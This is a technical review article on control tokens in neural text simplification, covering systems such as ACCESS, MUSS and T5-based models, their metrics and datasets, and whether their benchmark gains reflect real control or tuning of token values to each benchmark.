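# Control Tokens for Text Simplification and Language Model Steering: Real Control or Calibration to the Benchmark

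## How control tokens work in text simplification

Text simplification means rewriting a text to make it easier to read while keeping its meaning. It serves children, second-language learners, adults with low literacy, and people with aphasia, dyslexia or autism. In most research, a system takes a single sentence and returns a simpler version, which may be several shorter sentences. The system is usually a neural network of a kind first built for machine translation, with ordinary English as the source language and simple English as the target.

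A text simplification system learns one generic way of simplifying from its training examples, but its readers have different needs. A second-language learner may struggle with rare words, while some people with aphasia struggle with long sentences and complex clauses. Control tokens are meant to let one model serve both. A control token is a label that developers add to the model's input, during both training and use, to specify a property the output should have. For example, the label NbChars_0.8 stands for an output 80% as long as the source.

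Control tokens have raised scores on the standard simplification benchmarks, but it is less clear why. Developers have mostly chosen the token values by searching for the highest benchmark score, so part of the gain may come from matching the length and amount of editing that happen to score well on a given benchmark.

### Generating text from a source and a label

A sequence-to-sequence model has two parts. An encoder turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder writes the output one word (or piece of a word) at a time, consulting those vectors as it goes. For a source X and an output Y made of the words y₁ to yₙ, the model assigns a probability

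$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

where y with the subscript <t stands for the words already written. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Controlling Pre-trained Language Models for Grade-Specific Text Simplification*, describe controllable simplification as the same model with one more condition, a set of attributes V that the output should have:

$$P(Y \mid X, V) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X, V)$$

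The simplest way to supply V is to add a new item to the model's vocabulary and place it in the input, before or after the source sentence. The encoder learns a vector for the new item as it does for any word, and the decoder can use that vector at every step. The architecture and the training objective do not change.

### From politeness to school grades

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, used a token to control whether an English-to-German model chose the familiar or the polite word for "you". An English sentence often gives no clue as to which one fits. They used grammatical rules to label the German half of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles, which marked 0.48 million pairs as polite and 1.09 million as informal. They then added the matching token to the end of the English sentence. After training, the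 user picks the token. On 2,000 test sentences containing "you", the model produced 1,471 informal translations without a token and 64 when every sentence carried the polite one.

In that experiment, BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 20.7 without a token, 17.9 when every sentence had the polite token and 20.2 when every sentence had the informal token. It rose to 23.9 when each sentence had the label of its own reference translation. The same trained model produced all four scores, so the six-point spread comes entirely from how well the labels matched the references. Sennrich and colleagues used labels taken from the reference answers, known as oracle values, to simulate a user who knows what they want.

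Length control began in summarisation. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) compared four methods on headline writing. Two changed only how the trained model generated text, either by preventing it from stopping before the desired length or by discarding candidates outside a permitted range. The other two trained the model with length as an extra input. One fed in the number of bytes remaining at each step, and the other set the decoder's initial memory in proportion to the desired length. At 50 bytes, the methods that used length in training did better on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, scoring 20.78 and 20.87 against 20.00 and 20.08 for the other two. At 30 bytes the two approaches did not differ significantly. Kikuchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few headlines that short, since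 its headlines averaged 30% of the source length and a 30-byte limit required about 15%.

Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017), in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, replaced this machinery with a plain token. They sorted the training summaries of news articles into ten length bins of roughly equal size and put a marker for its summary's bin in front of each article. When the marker matched the reference summary's bin, ROUGE-1 rose from 37.73 to 39.16. They gave two reasons: the score heavily penalises a summary of the wrong length, and a model without the marker is bad at guessing the length, which even people find hard to predict.

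Real users have no reference summary to measure, so when no preference is stated, Fan and colleagues set the length and news-source markers to the constants that scored best on validation data. Together with a marker for a person or place named early in the article, this raised ROUGE-1 from 37.48 to 38.68. On a second dataset, a constant length marker added only 0.12 points at 75 bytes. Scoring on that dataset cuts summaries off at a fixed length, so it hardly penalises a length mismatch. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with much of the benefit on news coming from being close to the expected length. On the other hand, human raters preferred the controlled system to an earlier one in 59% of judgments, although the two systems differed in much more than a length marker.

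Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, took the method to a general language model with 1.63 billion parameters. CTRL has no source sentence to rewrite. It learns the probability of a text x given a control code c,

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

and trains with the usual language-modelling loss, the negative log-probability of each next word, with the code added as a condition. Most codes come free of charge from the origin of the text: Wikipedia, a product review, a particular Reddit forum, a web address. Given the opening words "A knife", the model continued with a horror scene under one code and with a customer's praise for a kitchen tool under another.

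In simplification, *Learning Simplifications for Specific Target Audiences* (Scarton and Specia, 2018) marked each source sentence with the US school grade of its intended reader. Compared with the same model without tokens, this reduced the mean error between the requested grade and the output's grade, measured by a standard readability formula, from 1.09 grades to 0.63. In one example, the model left a sentence about fire safety unchanged for grades 10 to 7 and split it in two for grade 6. For grade 3, it changed the opening "We want to reassure you that we take fire safety very seriously" to "We want to make sure people take fire safety very seriously", which is shorter and plainer but has a different meaning.

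Scarton and Specia also tried a second label, for the operation that turns the source into its reference (copying, rewriting, splitting or joining). With labels taken from the reference, the model scored 41.81 on SARI, the standard simplification measure, against 33.72 for the model with no token. When a simple classifier with an accuracy of about 51% predicted the labels instead, the score fell to 37.36, which erased more than half of the gain. A teacher who knows the grade of the class still doesn't know in advance whether the ideal rewrite of a given sentence is a split. The same difficulty affects every token that describes the rewrite rather than the reader.

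### ACCESS, step by step

Later work mostly builds on ACCESS, a system that Martin, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Controllable Sentence Simplification*. Its tokens describe the rewrite in numbers.

1. For each training pair, compute an attribute, such as the number of characters, on the source sentence and on the reference simplification.
2. Divide the reference's value by the source's. In early experiments ratios gave finer control than absolute values.
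3. Round the ratio to a bin of width 0.05 and cap it at 2, which leaves 40 possible values for each token.
4. Write the result as a token and put it in front of the source sentence.
5. Train the model on the labelled pairs with the ordinary loss.
6. In use, where no reference exists, put the same fixed value in front of every sentence.

The last step is to set the token's value for the whole corpus. A user may choose the value, or a developer may find it by search, as Martin and colleagues did for their benchmark results.

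ACCESS has four tokens. In the formulas below, x is the source, y is the reference, and vertical bars give a length in characters.

NbChars is the length ratio, and stands for the amount of compression:

$$\text{NbChars} = \frac{|y|}{|x|}$$

LevSim stands for the amount of rewriting. It builds on the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one string into another, and converts the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1. Martin and colleagues do not print the conversion, but a common one reproduces their figures:

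$$\text{LevSim} = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{|x| + |y|}$$

Here d counts an inserted or deleted character as one edit and a replaced character as two. A value of 1 means a copy of the source.

WordRank stands for the difficulty of the vocabulary. Rank all words by frequency, with the commonest first, and let r(w) be the rank of the word w. The measure takes the logarithm of each rank in a sentence and then the third quartile, Q₃, the point that three quarters of the values lie below:

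$$\text{WordRank} = \frac{Q_3\{\log r(w) : w \in y\}}{Q_3\{\log r(w) : w \in x\}}$$

If the word at that point has rank 10,000 in the source and rank 1,000 in the simplification, the ratio is 0.75, whatever the base of the logarithm. Because of the logarithm, a ratio fairly close to 1 can mean a large change in vocabulary.

DepTreeDepth stands for syntactic complexity. A dependency tree links every word to the word it depends on grammatically, and its depth is the longest chain of such links:

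$$\text{DepTreeDepth} = \frac{\text{depth}(y)}{\text{depth}(x)}$$

The paper defines this last token inconsistently, dividing the source's depth by the target's, which is the reverse of its general rule. The formula here follows the general rule, as do the paper's sample outputs, in which values below 1 tend to break a sentence into shallower ones.

The paper's worked example uses the source "He settled in London , devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching ." and the reference "He teaches in London ." Counting the spaces around punctuation, the source has 71 characters and the reference has 22. The length ratio is 22/71, or 0.31, which gives the token NbChars_0.3. For LevSim, the longest sequence of characters that the two strings share in order is 17 characters long. Turning the source into the reference therefore means deleting 54 characters and inserting 5, so d is 59 and the similarity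 is 1 − 59/93, or 0.37, which the paper writes as LevSim_0.4. In bins of 0.05, 0.37 would round to 0.35, so the printed example seems to round to one decimal place for illustration. The model receives NbChars_0.3, LevSim_0.4 and the source sentence as one line of input, and is trained to produce the four-word reference.

The example also shows that the tokens overlap, because LevSim partly measures length. However faithful the wording, a 22-character simplification of this source cannot have a LevSim above 44/93, or 0.47, because the deleted characters count as edits. To separate similarity from length, *MUSS* (2020), a successor to ACCESS that learns from paraphrases mined from the web, counts only replacements and ignores insertions and deletions. Other groups have added tokens for the ratio of word counts, the share of text copied from the source, and ten psycholinguistic features, according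 to Agrawal and Carpuat's survey.

### Why the model uses the token, and why it may not follow it

During training, the token's value always matches the reference. Many simplifications of the London sentence would be acceptable, from a light paraphrase to the four-word reference, and a model without tokens has to spread its probability over all of them. Adding NbChars_0.3 to the input makes the longer simplifications unlikely. A model that uses the token puts more probability on the reference, which lowers its loss, so training strengthens the model's use of the token. *MUSS* attaches true values to every source sentence "so that the model learns to rely on them".

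Information theory gives the size of this incentive. The lowest average loss that any model could reach is the entropy H of the output given its input, that is, the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. Since the source and the reference together fix the label V, adding the label lowers that floor by

$$H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, V) = H(V \mid X)$$

The token reduces the loss by exactly the amount of uncertainty about the label given the source. A label that can be worked out from the source doesn't reduce the loss, so training doesn't push the model to attend to it. A label with two equally likely values reduces the loss by one bit per sentence, and one with 40 equally likely values reduces it by 5.3 bits. Fan and colleagues similarly remark that control variables help most when they are hard to predict from the input, as length is. The reduction depends on true labels, so it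 doesn't guarantee anything about what happens when someone supplies a value that did not come from a reference.

A model can also rely too much on control tokens. Sennrich and colleagues worried that their translator would do badly without a politeness token, so they attached tokens to only a random half of the labelled sentences. They also gave half of the neutral sentences a random token, which taught the model to ignore politeness where it was irrelevant. ACCESS and MUSS take neither precaution.

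The decoder treats the control token as part of the input and generates a probable continuation. No step measures the finished sentence and rejects it if it is too long. Agrawal and Carpuat make the same caveat about the word "control", noting that the tokens encourage the desired properties in the output but do not enforce them. The difference between the requested value and the value measured in the output is the compliance error.

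A model can fail to follow a control token for several reasons. One is that the source text favors a different output. The German translation model rendered "You foolish boy" with the familiar pronoun even under the polite token, because such phrases seldom occur with polite address in film subtitles. Another is scarce training data, which Kikuchi and colleagues blamed for their results at 30 bytes. A third is that the requested values can be incompatible. For a length ratio r of 1 or less, LevSim can never exceed 2r/(1 + r), so an output half as long as its source has a similarity of at most 0.67. If a user asks for NbChars_0.5 and LevSim_0.9 together, the model will still return a sentence, but it will miss at least one of the two values.

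### How researchers score a simplification

SARI compares the system's output with both the source and one or more human references. It looks at n-grams, meaning sequences of one to four words, and at three operations: adding an n-gram that the source lacks, keeping one that it has, and deleting one that it has. For each operation and each length n, precision p is the share of the system's operations that the references also contain, and recall r is the share of the references' operations that the system carried out. The score combines them in this way:

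$$f_{op}(n) = \frac{2\,p_{op}(n)\,r_{op}(n)}{p_{op}(n) + r_{op}(n)}, \qquad F_{op} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} f_{op}(n)$$

$$\text{SARI} = \frac{F_{add} + F_{keep} + F_{del}}{3}$$

Papers report SARI scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a system turns the London sentence into "He taught in London", and the only reference is "He teaches in London". Counting single words and ignoring punctuation, the system kept the right three words and deleted the right seven, so it scores 100 for both operations. It scores zero for addition because it added "taught" where the reference added "teaches". Its average is 67. Keeping and deleting words account for two thirds of the score, which ties SARI to length even though the formula doesn't include length.

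*MUSS* reports that an unchanged copy of the source gets a SARI score of 26.29 on the TurkCorpus benchmark and 20.73 on ASSET (both described below). Human simplifications, each scored against the others, reach 40.04 and 44.87. Small differences between papers should be read with care because the scoring software has changed. ACCESS first reported 41.87 on TurkCorpus, but the same outputs score 41.38 under the corrected version that *MUSS* used.

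The Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL) estimates the US school grade at which a reader could cope with a text:

$$\text{FKGL} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The London source, with 10 words and 19 syllables, has a grade of 10.7, while its reference, with 4 words and 6 syllables, has a grade of 3.7. The formula doesn't compare the output with the source or a reference, so a system can lower its output's grade by cutting sentences short, even if the result is inaccurate or ungrammatical.

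BERTScore compares the output with a reference using the vectors that a language model assigns to their words. Researchers use it to assess the output's quality and how much of the meaning it keeps.

### The datasets, and how much they shorten

Four datasets dominate the research on English. They disagree considerably about how much a simplification should cut.

WikiLarge, the usual training set, has 296,402 pairs of sentences that software matched between English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, which volunteers write in plainer language. The source sentences average 21.7 words and punctuation marks, and the simplified ones average 16.0, a ratio of 0.74. A dataset description in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) notes that in a large fraction of the sentence pairs from the two encyclopedias, the sentences were misaligned or the Simple English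 one was not actually simpler.

TurkCorpus was created as a cleaner test set. It has 2,000 validation and 359 test sentences from Wikipedia, each with eight simplifications by workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The workers were told to paraphrase and to keep as much of the meaning as possible, so they cut little, and the average length ratio is 0.93. Papers that report results on the "WikiLarge test set", as the ACCESS paper does, are using these sentences. The WikiLarge training data and the "WikiLarge test set" therefore contain two quite different kinds of simplification.

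ASSET has the same 2,359 source sentences as TurkCorpus, with ten new simplifications of each. Its annotators saw examples of paraphrasing, compression and sentence splitting, and decided which to use. *ASSET* (2020), the paper that introduced the set, counts a simplification as compressed when it has less than 75% of the source's characters, which is true of 31.2% of the references in ASSET and 9.9% in TurkCorpus. Exact copies of the source make up 0.4% of ASSET and 16.3% of TurkCorpus. Human judges also found the ASSET versions simpler. *Metric-Based In-context Learning* (2023), which tested on both sets, gave more weight to ASSET for its wider range of rewriting.

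Newsela consists of news articles that professional editors rewrote for schools, with up to four simplified versions of each article at grade levels between 2 and 12. It is the only one of the four datasets that records the intended reader. In a commonly used selection of 94,206 training pairs, the average length falls from 23.4 words and punctuation marks in the original to 14.2 in the simplified version, a ratio of 0.61. The ACCESS experiments did not use Newsela because it requires a licence. Research groups have also extracted different sets of pairs from it. Scarton and Specia extracted 550,644, while Agrawal and Carpuat trained on about 470,000.

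| Dataset | Who simplified | References per source | Typical length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLarge (training) | Wikipedia volunteers, matched by software | 1 | 0.74 (words) |
| TurkCorpus | Crowdworkers told to paraphrase | 8 | 0.93 (characters) |
| ASSET | Crowdworkers free to cut and split | 10 | about 0.8 (characters) |
| Newsela | Professional editors | Up to 4, by grade | 0.61 (words); about 0.4 by a rough estimate in characters |

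*MUSS* estimated the figure of 0.8 for ASSET and the lower one for Newsela by comparing the average length of 50 random source sentences with that of 50 random, unmatched simplified ones. The Newsela estimate is far below the word ratio of the training pairs, and the small sample may explain some of the difference.

The same Wikipedia sentence should lose about 7% of its characters to resemble a TurkCorpus reference and about 20% to resemble one from ASSET. A model trained on WikiLarge without tokens receives no input indicating which benchmark it is being tested on. With a length token, a developer can adjust the model's output length to suit either benchmark by changing one number.

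## The case that control tokens give users real control

The case for control tokens starts from the fact that readers have different needs. A system that returns one generic simplification has to compromise between the needs of, say, a language learner and a person with aphasia, and neither can change the result. With control tokens, the reader (or a teacher or carer) can choose the version that fits.

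Martin and colleagues made this argument for ACCESS (AudienCe-CEntric Sentence Simplification). They also wanted users to decide how much risk to take. An imperfect system makes more mistakes the more it rewrites, so a cautious user could ask for an output close to the source and accept a smaller improvement. Users can also choose different values for each sentence, although the paper doesn't test this.

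Control tokens let users adjust the output without training a new model. According to *MUSS*, one training run took about 10 hours on eight graphics processors, while searching for the best token values for a new benchmark took about an hour on one processor. A user who already knows what they want only has to type a number. Demand for this kind of choice has continued since the early systems. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that rewrites Russian for learners at three levels of the European language scale, although it uses preference training to reach the level. In a manual check, 75% of the outputs matched the requested level in grammar.

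To give users real control, control tokens must change the output in the way the user asked and by roughly the right amount, while keeping it grammatical and preserving its meaning. They must also work outside the benchmark on which a developer tuned their values, because a teacher with a class of ten-year-olds has no benchmark to tune on.

### The ACCESS record and the response test

ACCESS scored 41.87 SARI on the WikiLarge test set, against 40.45 for the best earlier system, DMASS+DCSS. That system relied on a database of simple paraphrases extracted from 1,000 times more data than ACCESS trained on. ACCESS used a standard network and no outside data, and the same network without tokens averaged about four points lower on the validation sentences. The later correction to the scoring software lowered both systems' scores by about half a point, so the gap between them remained. Larger pretrained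 models have since scored higher than both.

However, the record SARI score is weak evidence of control because it comes from one setting (a length ratio of 0.95, a similarity of 0.75 and a WordRank of 0.75) used for all 359 test sentences. A user needs to know what happens when the setting changes. Martin and colleagues acknowledged that a higher SARI score does not show this, and they tested it separately.

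They trained a separate model for each token and ran it on the 2,000 validation sentences with requested values of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. For the length token, the output lengths formed four groups centred on the requested ratios, with little overlap. The other three tokens worked mainly by shortening the sentence. Deleting words lowers LevSim, removes difficult vocabulary and makes the dependency tree shallower, so a model can partly meet any of those requests just by cutting.

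Martin and colleagues therefore retrained these models with the length token added, and held it at 1.00 when generating text. With length held fixed, a drop in similarity had to come mostly from different wording. The similarity token still clearly affected similarity, while WordRank and DepTreeDepth had weaker effects on their attributes. This is a better test of control than the benchmark score because it varies the requested value and keeps the model from meeting it just by changing the length.

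The table shows the range of results for one of the paper's sample sentences, "Nocturnes is an orchestral composition in three movements by the French composer Claude Debussy." The last column gives each output's measured length ratio, counting the spaces around punctuation as the paper does.

| Requested values | Output | Measured length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| NbChars_0.75 | The source, with the name cut to "Claude Debus" | 0.98 |
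| NbChars_0.5 | "Nocturnes is an orchestral composition in three movements." | 0.61 |
| NbChars_0.25 | "Nocturnes is an orchestral composition." | 0.41 |
| LevSim_0.75, NbChars_1.0 | "Nocturnes is a piece of music for orchestra by the French composer Claude Debussy." | 0.86 |
| LevSim_0.25, NbChars_1.0 | A sentence about Debussy, "who wrote music for the orchestra when he was 17 years old" | 1.00 |
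| DepTreeDepth_0.25, NbChars_1.0 | "Nocturnes is a French orchestra. It was started by Claude Debussy in three movements." | 0.90 |

The output for a similarity of 0.75 is close to what users should get if control tokens give them real control. It explains "orchestral composition" in plain words and loses only the number of movements. Lower settings of the length token produced shorter outputs, but every output missed its target, by 0.11 to 0.23, so the good result over 2,000 sentences doesn't guarantee much for any one of them.

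The last two outputs both fail at an extreme value. The first changes the subject from the music to the composer and adds a claim about his age that isn't in the source. The second splits the sentence as requested but replaces a piece of music with an orchestra. A similarity of 0.25 produced a string of meaningless initials on a different source, about an asteroid.

The similarity request of 0.25 was probably impossible to meet sensibly. Even the sentence about Debussy's age has a LevSim similarity of at least 0.35 to the source, partly because two English sentences of this length share many letters in the same order by chance. It is hard to see how a faithful simplification at full length could score as low as 0.25. Martin and colleagues took the failures as a sign that the choice of value matters. The tokens can still give users control within a limited range, but someone has to find the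 limits and keep users inside them.

The response test has two gaps. Martin and colleagues plot the results but don't report the compliance error. They also tested only models with one or two tokens, while the model with the record score had three.

### Turning a paraphraser into a simplifier

A network trained on WikiLarge, as ACCESS was, will simplify to some extent even without control tokens. MUSS is stronger evidence because it can learn from paraphrases, in which neither sentence has to be the simpler one, and it then relies on the control tokens to make its output simpler.

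*MUSS* describes how its developers collected the English paraphrases:

1. They cut web pages into passages of one or more adjacent sentences, up to 300 characters long, and kept a billion of them.
2. They used an existing language model to turn each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.
3. For each passage, they looked up the eight nearest others and kept those within a fixed distance.
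4. They discarded pairs that were nearly identical, pairs in which one passage contained the other, and overlapping passages from the same page. They also removed any passage that appeared in the test data.

This produced about 1.2 million pairs. Some are only loosely related, such as a sentence about cancer cells breaking apart paired with one about brain cells dying. The developers then used these pairs and the four ACCESS tokens to train BART, a network that had already learned to restore corrupted text. The second passage in a pair could be shorter or longer than the first, and easier or harder to read, and the tokens recorded these differences. At test time the developers set the tokens to values that suit a simplification.

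The result was 42.65 SARI on ASSET, with no labelled simplifications in the training data. The best earlier system trained without them scored 36.67, and ACCESS, which did train on them, scored 40.13. The comparison with ACCESS is a little unfair, because it came out before ASSET existed and nobody had tuned its control token values for that benchmark. ACCESS stayed slightly ahead on TurkCorpus, for which its developers had tuned it, with 41.38 to 40.85.

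The first version of the paper, *Multilingual Unsupervised Sentence Simplification* (2020), gives scores for the same model without tokens. All four models in this table were trained on the mined paraphrases and evaluated on ASSET.

| Model | SARI | FKGL |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, no tokens | 38.03 | 9.41 |
| No pretraining, with tokens | 39.66 | 8.31 |
| BART, no tokens | 39.73 | 9.26 |
| BART, with tokens | 42.65 | 8.23 |

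The tokens raised BART's score by 2.9 points and the score of the network without pretraining by 1.6, and they lowered the reading grade by about one year in both cases. The source sentences have a grade of 10.0, so the paraphrasers without tokens had barely made them easier to read. The fall in grade is useful evidence because the developers chose the token values by SARI, not reading grade. However, shorter sentences alone could account for some of the fall.

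Still, the tokens don't account for most of the performance. BART without tokens already scored 39.73, higher than the 38.67 that DMASS+DCSS got on ASSET after training on real simplifications. Even with tokens, the outputs had a grade level well above the human references' 6.5.

The developers also tried training on examples of simplification, mining 2.7 million pairs in which the second passage was shorter, used more common words or split a sentence. Without pretraining or tokens, a network trained on these pairs scored 32.46, while one trained on paraphrases scored 38.03. With both BART and tokens, the two kinds of data gave almost the same score, 42.44 and 42.65. So a developer who has tokens and a pretrained network doesn't need to decide in advance what counts as simpler. But BART and the tokens were added together, so this comparison can't isolate how much the tokens helped close the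 gap.

The model's abilities still depend on its training data. When trained only on mined pairs, it split sentences in 3.5% of its outputs, compared with 34.3% after the developers added WikiLarge. They found that their mining method had failed to collect examples of splitting, probably because the vectors represent several sentences together poorly. A reader who needs long sentences broken up would get little help from the first model, even though it has a token for syntactic depth.

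The claim that MUSS needs no labelled simplifications also has an exception, because its developers chose the four token values by running up to 64 trials against a validation set of human simplifications. In an appendix, they test MUSS without that search by setting all four tokens to the same number, their rough estimate of the benchmark's typical length ratio from a small sample.

| Benchmark | Value for all four tokens | SARI with estimated value | SARI with searched values |
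|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 0.8 | 42.49 | 42.65 |
| TurkCorpus | 0.95 | 39.57 | 40.85 |
| Newsela | 0.4 | 36.16 | 38.09 |

On ASSET, one rough guess at the token values kept nearly all of the gain from the tokens, which is encouraging for users who can't run a search. On the other two benchmarks, the guess lowered scores by 1.3 and 1.9 points, and it is unclear how much of the gain remained because the results don't include BART without tokens. The guess also still depends on the benchmark, so a user with a new kind of text would have to know roughly how much shorter the simplified version should be.

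The method had mixed success in other languages. In French, a multilingual version with tokens scored 41.73, while a system that translated the text into English, simplified it and translated it back scored 33.48. But a network with neither pretraining nor tokens scored 39.25 when trained on the same mined French paraphrases, so most of the lead came from that data. In Spanish, the version with tokens scored about the same as the translation system.

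### Adding a token for the number of words

A model can meet a length token's character target by using shorter words, which usually helps the reader, or by dropping words, which often removes information. Sheang and Saggion (2021) tried to separate the two in *Controllable Sentence Simplification with a Unified Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer*. They added a fifth token to the ACCESS set, #Words, which specifies the ratio of words in the output to words in the source. If a user asks for the same number of words but half the characters, the model can comply only by choosing shorter words.

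They fine-tuned T5, another pretrained network, on WikiLarge. They trained a new model for each combination of tokens and searched for the best token values on each benchmark. The SARI scores were as follows:

| Model | ASSET | TurkCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, no tokens | 29.85 | 34.50 |
| T5-small, five tokens | 39.12 | 40.83 |
| T5-base, no tokens | 34.15 | 37.56 |
| T5-base, #Words only | 38.51 | 38.86 |
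| T5-base, length only | 39.58 | 38.95 |
| T5-base, DepTreeDepth only | 40.08 | 39.18 |
| T5-base, WordRank only | 41.40 | 41.44 |
| T5-base, LevSim only | 41.58 | 40.90 |
| T5-base, four ACCESS tokens | 44.91 | 43.31 |
| T5-base, five tokens | 45.04 | 43.00 |

Five control tokens raised the larger model's score by 10.9 points on ASSET and 5.4 on TurkCorpus. The small model, with about a quarter of the parameters, scored higher with tokens than the larger model did without them. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences of a few tenths of a point between four and five tokens mean little.

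T5's gain on ASSET is almost four times the 2.9 points that tokens added to BART in the MUSS ablation, probably because T5 hardly edited anything without tokens. Its outputs scored 89.0 BLEU on ASSET, close to the 92.8 for an unchanged copy of the source. BART trained on paraphrases scored 65.0 without tokens, because its developers had removed near-copies from the training pairs. Much of T5's improvement may therefore come from making it rewrite at all. This benefits readers, but a developer could achieve it in other ways, and it doesn't require the model to follow a particular number.

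When length was the only token, the search selected a ratio of 0.5 on ASSET, which is much shorter than the typical reference. With all five tokens, it selected 0.95. A length token used alone apparently has to produce every other kind of edit too, so its best value isn't simply the length of the references. The search also selected a word ratio of 1.05. Combined with the character ratio of 0.95, this means slightly more words in slightly fewer characters, so words are about 10% shorter on average. The new token was meant to produce this effect.

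The clearest evidence of control is in the example outputs. One source sentence lists six fields that surveyors use: geometry, engineering, trigonometry, mathematics, physics and law. With a requested character-length ratio of 0.5, the model with four tokens dropped three of them. The model with the word token, set to 1.0, kept all six and changed "mathematics" to "math". Its output was 0.71 of the source length, compared with 0.64 for the four-token model, so both missed the target. Across the 2,000 validation sentences, the model with the word token generally compressed less at the same requested length. The two length requests conflict, and keeping more words sacrifices some accuracy in character length.

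Sheang and Saggion concede that the word token doesn't significantly improve SARI and sometimes lowers it. This supports the argument for control, because tuning to the benchmark can't explain a change in the output that doesn't raise the score. However, the evidence consists of a plot and a few chosen examples, and the token doesn't entirely prevent cutting. At the same setting, both models deleted the word "inhabitants" from "The municipality has about 5700 inhabitants", leaving "has about 5700".

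Human raters scored 100 outputs of the five-token model on a five-point scale, giving it 4.30 for fluency, 3.99 for simplicity and 4.18 for keeping the meaning. BART with the ACCESS tokens did about as well, while DMASS+DCSS did significantly worse on all three. The raters didn't see outputs from T5 without tokens, and they saw only outputs generated with the token values that the search had picked. Their scores suggest that tuned settings give acceptable text, but don't show how well the model works for a user who wants different settings.

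### Control tokens in current language models

In *Taming CATS*, Hubarava and Gao (2026) applied the method to chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They started the model's reply with a token that sets an absolute target, such as a reading grade of 4, or a length ratio. They also measured compliance error directly, because SARI and similar scores don't measure whether an output hit its target and can reward copying.

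Readability control was fairly consistent. On a set of public administration texts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model missed the requested grade by 6.5 grades on average before training with the tokens and by 2.2 afterwards. A Qwen model of the same size missed by 1.0. On whole news articles, the same Llama model missed by an average of 7.8 grades after training.

Length was harder to teach. In the sentence-level datasets, the simple version is usually about as long as the original, so the models had few examples of real compression to learn from. The errors can still be small, such as 0.04 for the two 8-billion-parameter models on the administration texts, but a model that ignored the token and always kept the original length would also have a small error on data like that. Hubarava and Gao conclude that teaching models to compress on request will require datasets with a much wider range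 of length ratios.

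## The case that the gains come from tuning to the benchmark

A sceptic can accept that control tokens change the output and still doubt that higher benchmark scores show better simplification. ACCESS, MUSS and the T5 system all use the token values that scored highest on a sample of the benchmark. The models without tokens in the same papers had no such settings to adjust. On this view, the tokens let developers find out how much cutting and rewriting a benchmark's annotators did, and then make the model do about the same amount. Choosing token values this way is calibration. If the score rises only because the amounts match, and the rewriting is no better, the gain is a calibration artefact.

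### How developers search for the values

A search needs human simplifications to score against, and it takes them from the benchmark's validation set. TurkCorpus and ASSET gave their workers different instructions, but within each benchmark the validation and test references come from the same annotation effort. *MUSS* describes the procedure:

1. Pick a value between 0.2 and 1.5 for each of the four tokens.
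2. Put those values in front of every validation sentence and let the trained model simplify them all.
3. Compute SARI against the human references.
4. Change the values and try again, keeping the best combination so far.
5. After 64 trials, fix the winning values and use them for every test sentence.

A search of 64 trials is very sparse. In *How do control tokens affect natural language generation tasks like text simplification*, Li and Shardlow (2024) rebuilt the system with values in steps of 0.05. That allows 27 values for each of three tokens and 17 for the similarity token, or 334,611 combinations. The 64 trials cover about one in 5,000 of them.

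The search normally doesn't use the test sentences, so it isn't cheating in the usual sense. The gains also don't seem to depend on quirks of particular validation sentences. Li and Shardlow ran the search on ASSET's test set as well, to see how high the score could go. Three versions of their model, which differ in how they split the token's text into pieces, scored between 44.36 and 44.75. With values from the validation set, they scored almost as high, between 44.31 and 44.65. But this comparison can't detect a bias that both sets share, such as a typical length.

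They then skipped the search and set each token to the middle of its permitted range. The scores fell to between 43.34 and 43.99, so the search had added less than one point, a small part of the 10.9 points that tokens added to T5 on the same benchmark. However, the unsearched setting was lucky, because the middle of the range for length is 0.85, close to ASSET's typical ratio of about 0.8.

BERTScore, which the search wasn't optimising, was also lower with the searched values (between 0.76 and 0.81) than with the middle values (about 0.83). A sceptic would expect this, although a bolder rewrite can differ more from the references' wording without being worse.

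Rival systems were also tuned to SARI. According to Martin and colleagues, one earlier system returned its second most probable output instead of its first because the choice of candidate was tuned on SARI. *MUSS* notes that two unsupervised rivals were adjusted separately for each dataset. The complaint therefore applies less to comparisons between rival systems than to ablations, which compare a model with tokens to the same model without them. In ACCESS, the model without tokens got some benefit from SARI, which was used to decide when to stop training, but it had no token values to search over.

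A fairer ablation would give the untokenised model something to tune. *CUT* (Kariuk and Karamshuk, 2020) came close to this. Its model learns without matched pairs. It turns a simple sentence into a rough complex one, compares the two to compute the four ACCESS tokens, and learns to recover the original from the rough version and the tokens. For comparison, Kariuk and Karamshuk added penalties for length, closeness to the source and reading grade during generation to a version without tokens, and tuned the penalty strengths on validation data.

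On Newsela, the model scored 19.32 SARI with no control, 16.51 with the tuned penalties and 37.87 with tokens. With 5,000 labelled pairs added to the training data, the scores were 43.18, 42.47 and 46.88. The tuned penalties lowered the score in both cases, so tuning alone evidently doesn't guarantee a gain. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that the gains come from tuning. The test has a weakness, though, because the penalties were tuned for a compromise between SARI and reading grade, not for SARI alone.

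### How closely the chosen values follow the references

The best-known match between a control token setting and the benchmark is in ACCESS. The length ratio that scored best was 0.95, which is the closest available value, in steps of 0.05, to the 0.93 average of the human simplifications in the validation set. Length ratios vary much more widely among the WikiLarge training pairs.

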